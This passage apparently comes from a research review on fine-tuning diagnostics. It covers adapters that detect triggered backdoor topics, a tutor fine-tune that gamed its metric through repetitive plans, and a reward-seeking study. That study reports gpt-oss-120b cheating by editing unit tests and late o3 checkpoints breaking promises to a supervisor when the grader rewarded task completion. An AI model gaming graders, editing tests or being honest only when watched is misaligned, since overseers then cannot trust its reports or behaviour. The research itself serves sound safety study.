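In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own weight update. They made 4,760 fine-tunes of the same model, each of which brought up a particular topic only after a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

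A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Answers to the same question averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character that was not in its training data.

Another adapter learned to state the headline behind a set of news stories, and it also did better than simple questioning. But each adapter was essentially useless on the other's task, so a developer would have to know roughly what kind of change to look for, then make thousands of labelled examples of it.

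In these tests, the adapter describes behaviour that the researchers deliberately taught. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets a task closer to diagnosing a failed run, in which the model has to explain side effects that training did not explicitly target.

### What an empty result means

The published success rates don't show which of these methods is best. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers evaluated one weight-based method by how often it caught individual prompts that triggered a hidden behaviour. Minder and colleagues evaluated activation differences by how well an agent described a whole fine-tune. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would do on the other.

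Most of the rates also come from narrow laboratory fine-tunes, which are unusually easy to read. Ordinary post-training mixes many topics and goals, so no single topic runs through all the examples. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad chat training, even though such training changes a model's behaviour a great deal. Finding few or no traces after broad post-training is therefore not evidence that the model changed too little.

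### A tutor that scored better and taught worse

In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz examined a failed fine-tune, from its scores to its weights. They wanted AI tutors to adapt their teaching to the learner. A tutor model read a short description of a learner and planned five activities. For each activity, it made five choices, such as how much support to give, and briefly explained each choice. Every choice had four options. The metric scored each choice from −1 to +1 using tables based on theories of learning, then averaged the 25 scores.

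The researchers first scored plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote for 2,000 invented learners. Gemini's weights are not public, so they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, to correct the kinds of plan Gemini had done worst on. Each of the 589 training examples used the highest-scoring option for every choice and took its explanations from a bank of 100 stock phrases. Thirty-one educators rated plans from 1 to 5 before and after the correction, without knowing which had changed.

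| Plans | Metric | Educators' rating before | Educators' rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 lowest-scoring, replaced with the fine-tuned model's | rose from +0.05 to +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 highest-scoring, left unchanged | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

Within every plan, including those for 200 learners outside the training data, the fine-tuned model picked the same option for each kind of choice in all five activities. When the educators named the weakest aspect of a plan, 19% to 25% of their comments on the new plans mentioned monotony, compared with at most 3% for the originals.

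Repeating the same activity five times earns the highest possible score under this metric. The metric scores each activity separately against a fixed description of the learner, so the best option for the first activity is also the best for the other four.

Suppose a learner is building a skill and the goal is to remember or understand something. In the researchers' tables, "iterative practice" scores 0.75 and "representation building", which introduces the idea, scores 0.25. Five rounds of practice therefore average 0.75. Introducing the idea first and then practising four times averages 0.65, although most teachers would probably prefer this second sequence.

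Several measurements help to rule out too little change:

| Measurement | Result | Why "too little" is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | +0.37 on the 30 plans | The model moved far towards what the examples taught |
| Final training loss | about 0.003 | The typical training token had a probability of about 99.7%, so there was little left to learn |
| Explanations | 748 of 750 copied from the 100 phrases | The model had memorised the wording |
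| Location of the update | 75% to 93% of its energy in the output projection | Training had mainly changed how the model turns its final hidden state into tokens |
| Overlap with runs that kept the plans varied | 4.5% of the update's energy | The update was mostly not a smaller version of theirs |

The first three results are the strongest evidence. The location of the update is weak evidence alone, because a tiny update could also be concentrated in the output projection. Combined with the near-zero loss, it suggests the model learned to produce the training answers without much change in how it processes the learner's description.

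The overlap is harder to interpret. In the comparison runs, each example corrected only one kind of choice and left the rest varied. If the failed run had only stopped short of the same result, most of its update should lie in the directions those runs used. But the researchers trained each version only once, without fixing the random seed, and even successful runs on the same task can change the weights in very different directions. The comparison runs also gained at most about a third as much on the metric, and no educator rated their plans.

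Using a different model to write the new plans probably does not explain the result. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored +0.06 on the same 30 cases and repeated options about as often as Gemini. Educators did not rate those plans either. The stock phrases, which hardly mentioned the learner, may also have caused part of the fall in ratings. The model learned both the phrases and the repetition from its training examples, so the diagnosis is wrong change in either case.

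The researchers conclude that a valid measure can still be a bad training target. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the metric never measured what the educators valued. Before training, the educators gave similar ratings to the plans that scored lowest and highest on the metric, but 90% of those ratings were 4 or 5, which would make any relationship hard to detect. A developer should check a metric on plans of clearly different quality before training on it.

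Training longer on these examples would only reinforce the repetition. When the metric was changed so that the learner progresses between activities, repetition was the best strategy much less often, but the fine-tuned plans still scored slightly higher than the originals.

The learner descriptions also contained too little information about the learner's stage, which partly determines the right option. Neither of the two models nor a simple text classifier could reliably infer the stage from them, and more training cannot fix that. The fine-tuned model assigned "iterative practice" to all 200 new learners, and its score for that kind of choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04 while its overall average rose.

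### Two goals that earn the same reward

The tutor's wrong lesson was visible in its plans, but some wrong lessons have no effect on the answers that training rewards. Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a model for writing code that users want. The model may learn to follow users' wishes or to write whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both lessons produce the same code. To distinguish them, a researcher needs a case where the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

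Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create this conflict by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tune two copies of a model on synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did to implant false facts. One copy's documents state that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents state the reverse. The measure is

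gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

| What the model follows | Rate when the grader prefers comprehensions | Rate when users prefer them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
| Users | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Neither, and it always writes comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough, because a model that follows users might infer that they share the grader's taste and then write more comprehensions too. Early experiments used models trained to please a known party. Implanting a single belief changed the models' code by about the same amount whichever party the belief concerned.

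The contrast worked better. The researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly showed which party each version had been trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, possibly because its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning.

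A further check used a version of gpt-oss-120b that the safety group Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. This version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

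The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other, they said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
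|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader rewarded honesty, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% over reinforcement learning, but the other condition shows that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Anyone who tested only the first condition would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

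More of the same training would probably make this worse, because the gap grew over the run. Adding training tasks where the user's wishes conflict with a simpler goal may not help either. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences will earn high reward on those tasks too, so training would not penalize the habit.

The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The synthetic documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not check the models broadly for other changes. They had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. A gap near zero on a new model could therefore mean either that the model does not follow the grader or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.
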